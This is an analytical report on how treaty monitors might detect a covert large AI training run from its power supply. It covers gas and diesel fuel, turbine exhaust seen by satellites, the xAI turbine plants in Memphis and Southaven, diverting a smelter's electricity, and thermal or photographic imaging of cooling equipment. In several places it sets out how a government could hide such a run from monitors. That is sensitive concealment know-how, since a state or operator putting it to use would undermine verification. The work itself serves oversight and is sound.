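Like an electric utility, the gas pipeline operator installs the site's meter and has to plan for its demand every day. The 100 MW site needs a pipe only 15 to 20 cm wide, and the 1,000 MW site needs one about half a meter wide. Burying a new pipeline leaves a strip of bare soil that is visible to satellites until plants cover it again.

In the United States, operators of pipelines that cross state lines must publish daily the gas volumes scheduled at each delivery point. Gas traders watch these figures and would probably notice a new customer taking a steady 23 million cubic feet a day. Operators of pipelines that stay within one state generally don't have to publish, so traders could easily miss the same customer in Texas. European operators also publish daily flows, but China's state pipeline company publishes nothing as detailed, so a foreign intelligence service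 would need access to the company's control system, as it would for the grid.

National gas consumption totals wouldn't help detect either site. China uses roughly 41 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The 100 MW site would use 0.06% of that, and the 1,000 MW site 0.6%.

Customs records and ship-tracking data cover only imported fuel. Commercial firms track tankers by their radio transponders. A large LNG tanker delivers about 3,500 million cubic feet of gas, enough to run the 100 MW site for 150 days. The 1,000 MW site would use between six and seven cargoes in 100 days, and those ships would not look unusual in a country that receives around a thousand cargoes a year.

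Road traffic would be a better clue if the site used diesel. A 100 MW site would need twenty tankers a day, or one every 72 minutes, for months. Commercial satellite images would show the tankers and the storage tanks, and local people would notice them too. Two trucks a day at a 10 MW site would look like deliveries to a busy filling station or a bus depot. The operator could reduce traffic during the run by stockpiling diesel, but would still have to bring it in beforehand. The 100 MW site would burn about 420,000 barrels in 100 days, which would fit into four or five ordinary storage tanks at an oil terminal.

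Fuel tracking is weakest when a state produces its own gas. If the site is next to a gas field, the fuel may never enter a public pipeline or cross a border. The only record may be a state-owned company's production figure, which a government hiding a training run also controls. Russia and Iran have many gas fields, and China produces more than half of its own gas.

Oil fields also yield gas that producers burn in open flares when they can't sell it. Satellites map these flares every night, so a monitor could look for one that goes out with no new pipeline or processing plant nearby to explain it. The 100 MW site would use about as much gas as ten average flares, and the 10 MW site about as much as one. But flares go out for many innocent reasons, so a search like this could only produce a list of places to investigate.

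### Waste heat and exhaust gases

A turbine with a heat rate of 10 million Btu per MWh is 34% efficient. It burns 293 MW of fuel to produce 100 MW of electricity and releases the other 193 MW as heat. The electricity also becomes heat when the site uses it, so generating power on site roughly triples the site's total heat, and nearly two-thirds of that heat comes from the generators.

About 30 MW of this leaves as latent heat in water vapor, which does not directly warm the surroundings. Most of the rest leaves through a few exhaust stacks in gas far hotter than anything a data center's cooling system gives off, so a thermal camera can show whether a turbine is running. Fuel cells would add only 80 to 100 MW to the chips' heat.

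The generators do not have to be next to the chips. Southaven's turbines are about a mile from the data center they supply, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. An analyst who found such a plant would still have to follow its power line to the building that uses the electricity.

Burning gas also produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure because it absorbs certain colors of sunlight. The European instrument TROPOMI measures it daily over the whole world in patches of about 3.5 by 5.5 km. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry used TROPOMI to map individual power plants. They estimated that the smallest source they could detect emits about 0.11 kg of nitrogen oxides a second in ordinary conditions, and about 0.03 kg a second in the best conditions, such as over a desert with little other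 pollution. Dutch researchers have also detected gas-turbine compressor stations along a pipeline in remote Siberia.

The reference sites' emissions depend on their equipment. According to IEEE Spectrum, American limits for turbines go up to 25 parts per million in the exhaust, and ProEnergy's machines average 2.5. Large diesel generators without exhaust treatment emit about 6 grams per kWh.

| Facility power | Turbines at 25 parts per million | Turbines at 2.5 parts per million | Untreated diesel engines |
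|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.001 kg/s | 0.0001 kg/s | 0.02 kg/s |
| 100 MW | 0.012 kg/s | 0.001 kg/s | 0.17 kg/s |
| 1,000 MW | 0.12 kg/s | 0.012 kg/s | 1.7 kg/s |

TROPOMI could just about detect a 1,000 MW turbine plant with ordinary emissions, but would probably miss one with good exhaust treatment. It would miss a 100 MW turbine plant with or without that treatment. A 100 MW diesel plant emits about fourteen times as much as a turbine plant of that size with ordinary emissions, so it should be detectable if it stands away from cities and factories. A 10 MW diesel plant would emit too little to detect.

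Memphis provides a rough test of these numbers. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* said xAI's turbines were probably the city's largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides. The center's later chronology, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, cites a TIME article about a study that used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. Changes in weather and traffic can easily move a city's average by that much, so an analyst who didn't already know about the turbines would have had no reason to suspect them.

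Detection would be harder still in eastern China because its cities and factories emit so much nitrogen dioxide. A South Korean satellite measures the gas over East Asia every hour in daylight, which helps analysts separate a steady source from rush-hour traffic, but its measurements are less detailed than TROPOMI's.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis

xAI's two turbine plants are the best-documented case of outsiders working out how an AI data center gets its power. The company announced the first data center, later named Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024 and said little about its electricity supply. Turbines began to arrive soon afterwards. Residents noticed them, and on 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal charity, asked the county health department for the site's permits. The department had none.

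In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SELC then arranged a flight over the site, and photographs from 9 April showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of them were running. Thermal images from a second flight on 24 April showed more than 30 in operation. SELC had disproved the mayor's statement within days, but getting an accurate count had taken ten months from the announcement of the site.

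xAI later removed 20 turbines, and the county approved the other 15 in July 2025.

### The turbines at Southaven

By then xAI was planning a larger plant for its second data center, Colossus 2. In May 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reported that the company was considering 40 to 90 turbines. SELC had found this in documents before any of the plant's turbines arrived, when cameras could not have revealed the plan.

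On 16 July 2025 an xAI subsidiary bought the site of a former power station in Southaven. Two weeks later Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it considered turbines on trailers "mobile sources", which needed no air permit if they stayed a year or less. The first turbines arrived on 1 August. The regulator therefore knew about the plant from the start, but neighbors had no public notice of it. According to SELC, the first public sign that turbines were running there was neighbors' noise complaints in November.

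Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* then provided the first thermal images. The nonprofit newsroom flew a drone over the site in late January 2026, and experts who examined the footage counted 15 turbines running. Public records Floodlight obtained showed that xAI had used at least 18 of the 27 turbines on site since November. These findings are consistent, because a thermal image shows only the turbines running at that moment, and operators keep spares.

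Noise would give a treaty body no warning before a training run began. The first 18 turbines had arrived by the end of August, two months or more before the first public noise complaint, but the records show them in use only from November, so the neighbors seem to have complained soon after the turbines started. Those 18 turbines could deliver about 360 MW. With the inputs used for the reference sites, that would have powered enough H100s to pass the lowest proposed training limit in three hours.

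In July 2026 Reuters reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2, about double the 27 it had acknowledged. The regulator's correspondence with xAI's consultants, which Reuters had requested, placed 57 of the turbines at Southaven and two at another site that Reuters could not locate. The documents thus revealed two turbines that a photographer would not have known where to look for.

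The figure of 27 was correct when xAI gave it. The Mississippi commission's list shows that the 27th turbine arrived on 6 January 2026 and the next one on 24 March. After that, outside counts lagged behind deliveries. In a lawsuit filed in April, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, counted at least 27 turbines as of 7 April, but the list shows 37 on that date. Southaven already had 67 on the day Reuters published its count, and the last two arrived the next day. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* correctly describes the final 69 as more than double the number xAI had acknowledged, but xAI brought in all the extra turbines after it gave that number.

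Thomas combined permits and company filings with satellite images from May 2026 and estimated the total operating capacity of the two Colossus power plants at 1,498 MW. He came closer than the plaintiffs, but his total is somewhat low. According to the commission's list, Southaven alone had about 1,460 MW on the date of his images, without counting the first plant.

The state and the company signed the order containing this list on 30 July. It barred further trailer turbines and set a retirement date for each existing one. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, reported the first removals on 31 August. The number removed matched the number of turbines whose retirement dates had passed by then.

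On 19 October a federal judge refused to let the US Justice Department end the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's turbines. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's attempt to end it, finding that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports. The court had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop using them. Mississippi's regulator replied that the ruling did not bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

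xAI now also uses eight converted jet engines to help power Colossus 2, according to Udinmwen's *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (2026). Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (2026) traces the finding to state permit files and satellite images and gives the engines' output as up to 50 MW each, or 400 MW together. These engines do have state permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*, although SELC has challenged them.

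### Which evidence would survive in a closed state

Outsiders used images to count the turbines on a site and to see how many were running on a given day. Nearly everything else came from documents, including the plan for the second plant, the lack of permits, each machine's type and capacity, and the existence of a third location. The photographers had learned where to go from residents and a public announcement.

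A closed state could withhold the documents and keep aircraft and drones away, and outsiders would have no public records law or independent court to force disclosure. Mississippi's regulator knew about the turbines before they arrived and let them run without permits, even though it had no interest in keeping the project secret. Foreign monitors can expect far less help from officials taking part in a covert run.

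Satellite images would still be available. Thomas's team used them to count 18 of a planned 32 piston engines, of about 4 MW each, at a data center in Ohio. A row of trailer-mounted turbines in the open is easier to count than those engines, whether in China or Mississippi. Intelligence agencies also have better sensors than a charity using a borrowed plane, and can observe a suspected site repeatedly.

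Analysts would still need a reason to look at the site and to suspect AI. xAI had announced that it was building a data center. Without that announcement, Southaven would have looked like a group of gas turbines on the site of an old power station, where analysts would expect to find them. A 1,000 MW plant would need 33 or more of the largest trailer-mounted turbines and should stand out anywhere. A 100 MW plant needs only four or five, and oil fields, mines and ordinary utilities use groups of that size all over the world.

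## Taking over an industrial site's electricity

A government could take over a factory's existing electricity supply instead of building a new grid connection or installing turbines. A large aluminum smelter draws several hundred megawatts day and night, and its lines, transformers and supply contracts are already in place. If computers drew exactly as much power as the smelter had, monthly meter readings would look the same.

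Online discussions credit Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, with a simple version of this idea, in which China puts a data center inside a steelworks and uses the power the steelworks already draws. The idea is sound as far as the electricity goes, but the factory also has to stop making something, and the absence of some products is much easier to notice than the absence of others.

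### What is already in place

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a current through alumina (aluminum oxide) dissolved in molten salt at about 960 °C. If the current stops for more than a few hours, the contents of the cells freeze, so operators keep the current nearly constant.

The smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, closed in 2022, but its grid connection remains. According to a plan the data center company TeraWulf filed with the state in August 2026, five existing 161-kilovolt circuits can supply the site with 482 MW. With the inputs used for the reference sites, that would power about 344,000 H100s, enough to pass the highest proposed training limit within 100 days. The regional power market still lists the connection under the name of Century, the smelter's former owner.

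Many smelters also have a captive power plant, a power station they own that supplies them directly. The grid operator then sees only the site's net purchases or sales, and an energy balance of the public grid leaves out the electricity the site generates and uses itself. The power plant already receives coal and gives off smoke and steam, and none of this would change if the electricity went to computers.

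A monitor knows where these sites are. *Different technology packages for aluminium smelters worldwide* lists 249 smelters and 280 captive power units that burn fossil fuels. An intelligence service could regularly check every smelter on such a list, although adding steelworks and chemical plants would make the list much longer.

Replacing a smelter with a data center leaves a trace in the electricity. Smelters use very large rectifiers to convert the grid's alternating current to direct current, and these distort the current in a different pattern from a data center's power supplies. TeraWulf's agreement with its utility limits such distortion and makes the utility responsible for finding the source, so the utility has a reason to measure it. A foreign monitor would need those measurements, and a factory with its own power station may not share them with any utility.

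### The missing metal

Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 13.5 to 14 MWh, so the electricity diverted from a smelter translates directly into lost metal:

Lost output = diverted power × hours ÷ electricity per tonne

Diverting 100 MW from a smelter for 100 days would take 240,000 MWh, enough to make 17,000 to 18,000 tonnes of aluminum at the table's rate of 13.75 MWh per tonne. The table compares this lost production with China's output, taken as 45 million tonnes a year. That is roughly the cap China set on smelting capacity in 2017, according to Developments Today's *The World's Biggest Aluminum Producer May Have Turned a Corner on Emissions*, and Chinese smelters now run close to it.

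| Diverted power | Metal lost in 100 days | Metal lost in a year | Share of China's output | Fewer truckloads a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,750 tonnes | 6,400 tonnes | 0.014% | 2 |
| 100 MW | 17,500 tonnes | 64,000 tonnes | 0.14% | 20 |
| 1,000 MW | 175,000 tonnes | 640,000 tonnes | 1.4% | 200 |

China publishes no error margin for its aluminum statistics. Independent estimates of a country's output could easily differ by 1 or 2%. The 1,000 MW site would reduce output by about that much, and the 100 MW site by roughly a tenth of that. Output also changes for innocent reasons. Drought has forced smelters in Yunnan, a Chinese province that relies on hydropower, to shut more than a million tonnes of annual capacity at a time, equivalent to about 1,600 MW. *Global copper and nickel smelting rebounds in August, satellite data shows* reports that Chinese authorities rationed power to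 smelters during a heatwave. A government could easily blame a shortfall on events like these.

The loss is much larger relative to a single smelter. One that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about 470 MW, so diverting 100 MW would cut its output by about a fifth. Diverting 1,000 MW would take the entire supply of more than two such smelters. Diverting 10 MW would reduce output by only 2%, which even the smelter's staff might not find odd. The largest cells use about 2 MW each, so the operator would need to switch off only five, and a smelter normally has a few cells out of service for relining.

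Deliveries of raw materials would fall along with output. Each tonne of aluminum takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina and 0.4 tonnes of carbon anodes, the blocks that carry current into the cell. Including the metal shipped out, the 100 MW diversion would cut freight by nearly 600 tonnes a day, or 20 trucks of 30 tonnes. A state-owned smelter could report metal it never made, but the false figure would have to agree with what alumina refineries shipped and what customers received. The smelter could also buy metal to fill the gap. At $3,000 a tonne, 17,500 tonnes would cost about $50 million, far less than the chips.

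Other industries would lose very different amounts of product if they gave up the same amount of electricity. The table's figures for electricity use are typical values, and individual plants vary.

| Product | Electricity per tonne | Output lost by diverting 100 MW for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon for solar panels | 60 MWh | 4,000 tonnes |
| Aluminum | 13.75 MWh | 17,500 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 2.4 MWh | 100,000 tonnes |
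| Steel from electric furnaces | 0.45 MWh | 530,000 tonnes |

Steel is the worst of these for a covert program. An electric steelworks that gave up 100 MW would make 5,300 tonnes less steel a day and take in about that much less scrap, a drop of about 370 truckloads. Steelworks with blast furnaces often generate their own electricity by burning gas from the furnaces, so stopping the furnaces would also cut off the fuel. Chemical plants usually turn chlorine into other products on site, so making less chlorine would slow production of those too. Polysilicon involves little freight, and Chinese factories have recently been able to make far more of it than they can sell, so a partial shutdown there would not be surprising.

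Diverting power from a factory that closed years ago causes no loss of output, but the renewed electricity use can give the diversion away. The Hawesville lines have carried very little power since 2022, and a sudden 482 MW load would be as obvious to the dispatchers as any other new customer's. Diversion hides the load only if the factory was running until recently or the state can pretend that it still is.

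### How well satellites track factories

Metal traders already pay for satellite estimates of smelter activity. Earth-i, a British company, looks for the heat of furnaces and slag in satellite images. According to its *Savant FAQ*, the company's software marks each copper smelter as active or inactive and weights the results by capacity to produce a daily index. The index covers 70 to 80% of the world's copper smelting capacity and, according to Earth-i's *Savant (Metals Smelting Insight)*, 85% of China's.

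*An AI-enhanced multi-sensor multi-operator EO approach to bring transparency* (Pradhan, 2022) claims that Earth-i's data have a correlation of 0.9 with productivity 90 days later. It compares the results for Chile with copper production figures from the International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body. The correlation is Earth-i's claim about its own product, and nobody seems to have checked it independently.

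Even if the claim is right, a treaty monitor needs to know about one particular smelter, while traders want to know total supply, where errors at individual smelters partly cancel. If that one smelter gave up a fifth of its power, the index would still count it as active. There would also be false alarms, because Earth-i reports that heat readings are inconsistent at about 10% of smelters. This can make a working smelter appear inactive, so Earth-i also checks for smoke. The same rate among the world's 249 aluminum smelters would produce about 25 doubtful cases. Earth-i leaves more than 30 other copper smelters out of the index because it can't reliably tell whether they are active.

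Complete shutdowns are easier to see. Pradhan shows that radar images revealed an outage at the Chambishi copper smelter in Zambia from 6 June to 21 July 2020. The outage lasted less than half as long as a 100-day training run.

Aluminum is probably harder to track than copper because the cells are indoors and a solid crust covers the molten salt. Earth-i's *Savant* lists aluminum and steel among the original research project's aims, but the commercial service covers copper and nickel. No accuracy figure for aluminum appears to be public, which matters because aluminum smelters are the most suitable sites for this kind of diversion.

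Public evidence is better for steel. *Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, used 1,246 images taken by Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites between 2016 and 2024. The researchers counted unusually hot spots, 20 meters across, at two Spanish steelworks and compared the yearly counts with industry figures for Spain's production. Most comparisons gave an R² above 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

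That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison covered only nine years and the researchers forced the fitted line through zero, which tends to produce a high R² even when the ups and downs match poorly. They also had no production figures for the two works, so they split Spain's total between the two by capacity, although electric furnaces elsewhere made about 69% of the country's steel in 2024.

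The 2024 prediction is a fairer test. The estimates for Spain ranged from 8.8% too low to 5.7% too high, depending on the method. Spanish output changed by only about 4% from 2023, so repeating the 2023 figure would have been about as accurate. The errors reached 14.6% in France and 15.1% in Germany.

The same images were more useful for detecting large changes in individual pieces of equipment. They showed two coke ovens at Gijón returning to full operation in 2020 and 2021 after years out of use. They also showed activity falling by about 50% at one furnace and 30% at another in 2020, when the pandemic cut production to roughly half of capacity in the worst months. An analyst could probably use such images to notice a steelworks losing half its output, but probably not a tenth.

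Hot-spot methods also miss many of the steelworks that use the most electricity. TransitionZero, which estimates steel production for the emissions-tracking coalition Climate TRACE, limits its satellite method to plants with blast furnaces. In another test of totals, Banque de France found that a satellite index of cement factory activity predicted official production and construction figures better than the usual forecasting models.

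### How well satellites track power stations

A captive power plant that kept running after its smelter had stopped would be a strong clue. An analyst would need to estimate the activity of both to spot the mismatch.

Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, used machine learning in 2018 to estimate from satellite images how heavily coal power stations were running. It reported an average precision of 91% for plants in the United States and 92% for those in the European Union, where public data on plant use are available for comparison. These figures are for plants grouped by area, so they are weak evidence of the method's accuracy at a single plant. Accuracy depended on clouds, the time between images, the type of cooling and the size of the plant. Carbon Tracker then applied the method to China, where it could not check the results in the same way.

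Climate TRACE estimates the output of some power stations from the water vapor that rises from their cooling towers and chimneys. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* restricts its cooling-tower method to plants of at least 50 MW with a suitable type of tower. When compared with reported generation at 236 plants in 17 countries, the estimates had a typical error of 1.75 TWh a year, equivalent to 200 MW of continuous output.

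*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) independently checked Climate TRACE's estimates against American emissions data based mainly on chimney monitors and fuel records. For the 65 plants estimated from satellite images, the average difference in 2019 was −1.1%, but the differences had a standard deviation of 46%, and only 28 of the 65 estimates were within 20% of the comparison figure.

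For another 1,726 American plants, Climate TRACE had no satellite estimate and assumed that each ran as much as the national average for its fuel. Fewer than 9% of those estimates were within 20%. Such an estimate can't reveal a change at a single plant. Gurney and colleagues report that Climate TRACE used this method for 87.5% of the power stations it covered worldwide.

Errors this large rule out a precise energy balance of a factory from space. Suppose a 600 MW captive plant supplies a smelter, and the operator diverts 100 MW of its output to a covert training run. The plant's output stays the same, so an analyst would have to notice that the smelter is using 17% less power, which current methods can't do. But they have a reasonable chance of recognizing a plant running at full power next to a smelter that has shut down completely.

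Satellites that measure carbon dioxide directly would add little. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) reports that NASA's two instruments struggle to detect coal plants below 900 MW, which make up 94% of all coal plants. The instruments detected only 29% of the emissions from 1,060 American power stations.

Building a new captive plant would be much easier to spot than using an old one. According to Global Construction Review, the environmental group CoalSwarm used satellite images to identify 259,000 MW of new coal capacity under construction in China, much of it unreported.

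### How long a conversion takes

American companies are openly converting old smelter sites because their grid connections are valuable. Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* (2026) announced the sale of the Hawesville smelter site to TeraWulf on 2 February 2026. TeraWulf signed its electricity agreement on 20 March and announced on 6 July that the AI company Anthropic would lease the site's data center for 20 years. In mid-August, more than six months after the sale, contractors were still demolishing the smelter.

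TeraWulf's project is easy to distinguish from the normal operation of a smelter. The company expects 800 to 1,000 construction workers and plans to spend $3.5 to $4 billion on buildings and permanent equipment. It is also installing a closed-loop cooling system and needs backup generators.

More sites may follow. Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site to Bitcoin Miner* (2026) reported in April that Alcoa, the largest American aluminum producer, had been trying to sell ten former smelter sites. Alcoa was close to selling one in upstate New York to NYDIG, a Bitcoin mining company.

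Hawesville is probably a poor guide to how quickly a state could covertly convert a plant, because TeraWulf is clearing the site there for new buildings, and a state trying to hide its work would want to keep the old ones. xAI's first data center in Memphis is a better comparison because it occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory. The data center took about four months to start running.

A smelter would need more preparation than an empty appliance factory. Crews would have to remove the cells, whose used linings are hazardous waste, and install cooling equipment. They would also need new transformers, because the smelter's rectifiers supply direct current at far too high a voltage for servers. A reasonable guess is that the work would take four months to a year for 100 MW and at least a year for 1,000 MW.

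The work also creates a gap in the site's electricity use, from when the operator switches the cells off until the computers start. Utility records could show this gap, as could a captive power plant running at low output for several months. The operator could avoid the gap by putting the computers in another building and switching the cells off as the computers came on. That building would be new or newly converted, so satellites would have another chance to detect construction.

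### What remains for an analyst or an inspector

Using an existing factory avoids several of the clues that would reveal a new site. It needs no new power lines, and fuel continues to arrive as before. Neighbors are already used to noise and trucks. Cooling towers are common at large factories, so excess cooling equipment is a weaker sign there than at a small building.

Heat remains useful for detection if the whole smelter closes and a data center takes over its electricity. About half of a smelter's electricity ends up as chemical energy in the metal and the rest becomes heat, whereas a data center turns all of it into heat. The site would therefore release about twice as much heat for the same electricity, but at tens of degrees instead of hundreds. Sensors that find hot furnaces would show the smelter going cold but wouldn't detect the warm air from the computers.

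A working smelter also produces a strong magnetic field. Its cells are connected in a long series, and the largest series carry about 500,000 amperes down one hall and back along another. If the halls are a kilometer long and 60 meters apart, the field is very roughly 400 nanotesla 2 km away. The Earth's field normally varies by a few tens of nanotesla over a day, so a magnetometer outside the fence could in principle detect when the whole series stopped. It would not detect the loss of 50 cells out of 300, because the same current would still flow through the others.

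Commodity analysts would notice a large smelter closing because closures affect prices. They follow individual Chinese plants through traders, alumina suppliers and satellites. They would have no particular reason to suspect AI, though, since smelters also close because of power shortages, pollution rules or low prices. A closed smelter would be suspicious if its power station kept running without selling more electricity to the grid. Someone would have to compare the metal data with the power data to notice this, and metal traders have little commercial reason to do so.

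An inspector inside the site could tell within minutes whether it was still smelting by asking to see molten metal coming out of the cells. Staff numbers would also be revealing, since the Hawesville smelter employed more than 600 people, while TeraWulf expects to need about 95, plus perhaps as many again from its tenant.

If only part of a smelter had closed, an inspector would have to visit every hall, because the working cells would still produce metal, heat and truck traffic. Diverting 100 MW would put about 50 of the largest cells out of use, which is hard to explain as maintenance. If only 10 MW were diverted, the inspector would have to find the computers themselves.

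## Heat and cooling equipment seen from above

Hiding a data center's power supply does not hide its heat. Computing stores no energy, and the signals that leave the building carry almost none, so a 100 MW site gives off about 100 MW of heat whether its power comes from the grid, turbines or a smelter's old supply. Analysts can search satellite images for the heat itself or for the cooling equipment, which has so far been much easier to see.

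### How the heat leaves the building

A 10 MW hall can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, so each square meter has to shed 5,000 watts, about five times what strong sunlight delivers. Very little of that heat leaves through the roof, which stays close to the outside temperature. The air under the roof may be at 35 °C, and on a 20 °C day a well-insulated roof lets through about 4 watts per square meter, less than a thousandth of the total. If all the heat had to radiate from the roof, the roof would reach about 270 °C and any thermal satellite would detect the building.

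Almost all the remaining heat leaves through the cooling equipment. Air-cooled chillers use fans to blow outside air over hot coils. If the air warms by 10 °C, a 10 MW site must move about 830 cubic meters of air per second. Cooling towers evaporate water instead, about 350 tonnes a day at a 10 MW site if evaporation removes all the heat.

A thermal camera detects little of the warm air or vapor that cooling equipment releases, because it works at wavelengths that clean air lets through, and air emits very little infrared at those wavelengths. It can detect the hot coils and fan housings, which may be 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. Cooling towers are less conspicuous in thermal images because evaporation keeps them only slightly warmer than the air. On a sunny day, a tower working at full capacity can be cooler than the asphalt next to it. In cold weather, however, its vapor condenses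 into a white plume that is easy to see in ordinary images.

### What a thermal satellite records

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it warms. A roof at 30 °C emits about 14% more than the same roof at 20 °C. Water vapor in the atmosphere absorbs part of this radiation and adds some of its own. A detector on the satellite measures the radiation arriving from each patch of ground, and software converts the reading into a temperature, correcting for the atmosphere and for how well the surface emits.

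Pixel size matters most for small sites, because the detector records one average for everything inside a pixel. Landsat satellites have thermal pixels 100 meters across, so one pixel covers 10,000 square meters, five times the area of the 10 MW building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the capacity of an air-cooled chiller at a few hundred tons of refrigeration, and 300 tons is about 1 MW. The table assumes 1 MW chillers that each cover 30 square meters and are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. It compares Landsat with ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument with pixels of about 70 meters, and with commercial images with 3.5-meter pixels.

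| Facility power | Chillers | Area they cover | Most they could warm a Landsat pixel | Most they could warm an ECOSTRESS pixel | 3.5-meter pixels they fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10 | 300 m² | 0.3 °C | 0.6 °C | 24 |
| 100 MW | 100 | 3,000 m² | 3 °C | 6 °C | 245 |
| 1,000 MW | 1,000 | 30,000 m² | 10 °C | 10 °C | 2,450 |

The warming figures are best cases for detection because they assume that as many chillers as possible sit within one pixel. At large sites, the chillers usually stand in rows around several buildings and warm many pixels slightly. Landsat can measure differences of about 0.1 °C, but neighboring roofs often differ by several degrees for reasons unrelated to computers, so a rise of 0.3 °C would not stand out.

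The roof's material causes some of these differences. A painted roof emits infrared well, but bare metal emits little and mostly reflects the cold sky, so it can look tens of degrees colder than it is. The sun causes others, because Landsat passes over at about ten in the morning, when dark roofs are already much warmer than pale ones. Night images avoid most of the sun's effect, but Landsat takes few of them.

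Clouds block thermal imaging. The two Landsat satellites launched in 2013 and 2021 together pass over a site every eight days, or about 12 times during a 100-day run. If clouds hide the site half the time, an analyst gets about six usable images.

Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking temperature over time. A data center runs day and night, so it may stay within a narrow temperature range while other buildings warm and cool. This method seems promising for cooling equipment, though probably not for an insulated roof. It requires images from several times of day. A cold-storage warehouse or a chemical plant could look similar, since its cooling equipment may also never stop.

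### Free and commercial thermal images

Landsat images are free and go back decades, so an analyst can compare a suspected site with the same spot before the computers arrived. Images from ECOSTRESS, an instrument NASA put on the International Space Station in 2018, are also free. The station passes over a place at a different time of day on each visit, so analysts can compare day and night images. The station's orbit covers all of China but not Moscow or most of Russia.

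SatVu, a British company, makes much sharper thermal images. SatVu (2025) published one with 3.5-meter pixels that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company described it as showing near-real-time activity, but its first satellite, HotSat-1, had failed in December 2023 and the second was not yet in orbit, so the image was probably about two years old. It shows that equipment at one of the largest bitcoin mines in the United States is visible from space, but it doesn't show that equipment at a 10 MW site would be.

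SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Teague and colleagues, writing in September, say it takes images by day and night but is poorly suited to measuring absolute temperatures, because it works at shorter infrared wavelengths than the sensors that measure sea temperature. This should matter less to a monitor looking for data centers, who mainly needs to know whether the fans are warmer than the roof beside them. Night images would be more reliable, because reflected sunlight adds to the reading at those wavelengths during the day.

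One satellite with a narrow view is better suited to checking a list of addresses than to searching a country. Baker and colleagues likewise expect infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, thinks HotSat-2 would probably show useful detail at data centers but leaves testing this to future work. No one appears to have published such a test on unidentified sites, so the smallest data center that a 3.5-meter thermal image can reveal isn't publicly known.

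### Whether data centers warm the land around them

Coarse sensors would be more useful if a data center warmed its neighborhood. A claim that data centers raise nearby temperatures by 2 °C has spread far enough to worry people who live near planned sites. One of them commented on the blog of Andy Masley, who writes about AI and the environment. The commenter complained that people were repeating the figure as anecdote and thought the paper behind it was flawed. The comment doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but simple arithmetic also gives reason to doubt it.

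The 100 MW site's heat comes to 32 watts per square meter if spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1 km, and 1.3 watts per square meter over a radius of 5 km. Keeping the ground 1 °C warmer takes very roughly 15 watts per square meter, so the site could warm the surface by about 2 °C out to 1 km and by less than 0.1 °C out to 5 km. These warming figures are too high because they assume that all the heat goes into the ground, whereas most of it rises with the warm air.

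Construction can easily have a larger effect. Replacing a field with roofs and asphalt may warm the surface by several degrees on a summer day, whether the new building is a warehouse or a data center. A monitor who sees a new warm patch on a Landsat image can therefore conclude only that something was built there, which an ordinary photograph would also show.

### Estimating power by counting fans

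Ordinary photographs have been more useful than thermal images for estimating how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. In China the substation is often indoors, but cables still lead out of the building.

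Analysts first identify the type of cooling, because a fan on a cooling tower and a fan on a chiller handle very different amounts of heat. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the size of the fans. To convert these into cooling capacity, Epoch AI uses relationships that it found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas give the power:

Computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

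Facility power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's usual rule. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) combines this method with regulatory filings and estimates that the computers at the whole site now draw 237 MW.

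The Omaha example also shows that a small site may have little cooling equipment visible from above. Each of the 14 fans handles 15 MW, so a 10 MW site could in principle need only one, though most operators would install spares or several smaller fans. If the site used air-cooled chillers, it would need about ten, each with a dozen or more fans.

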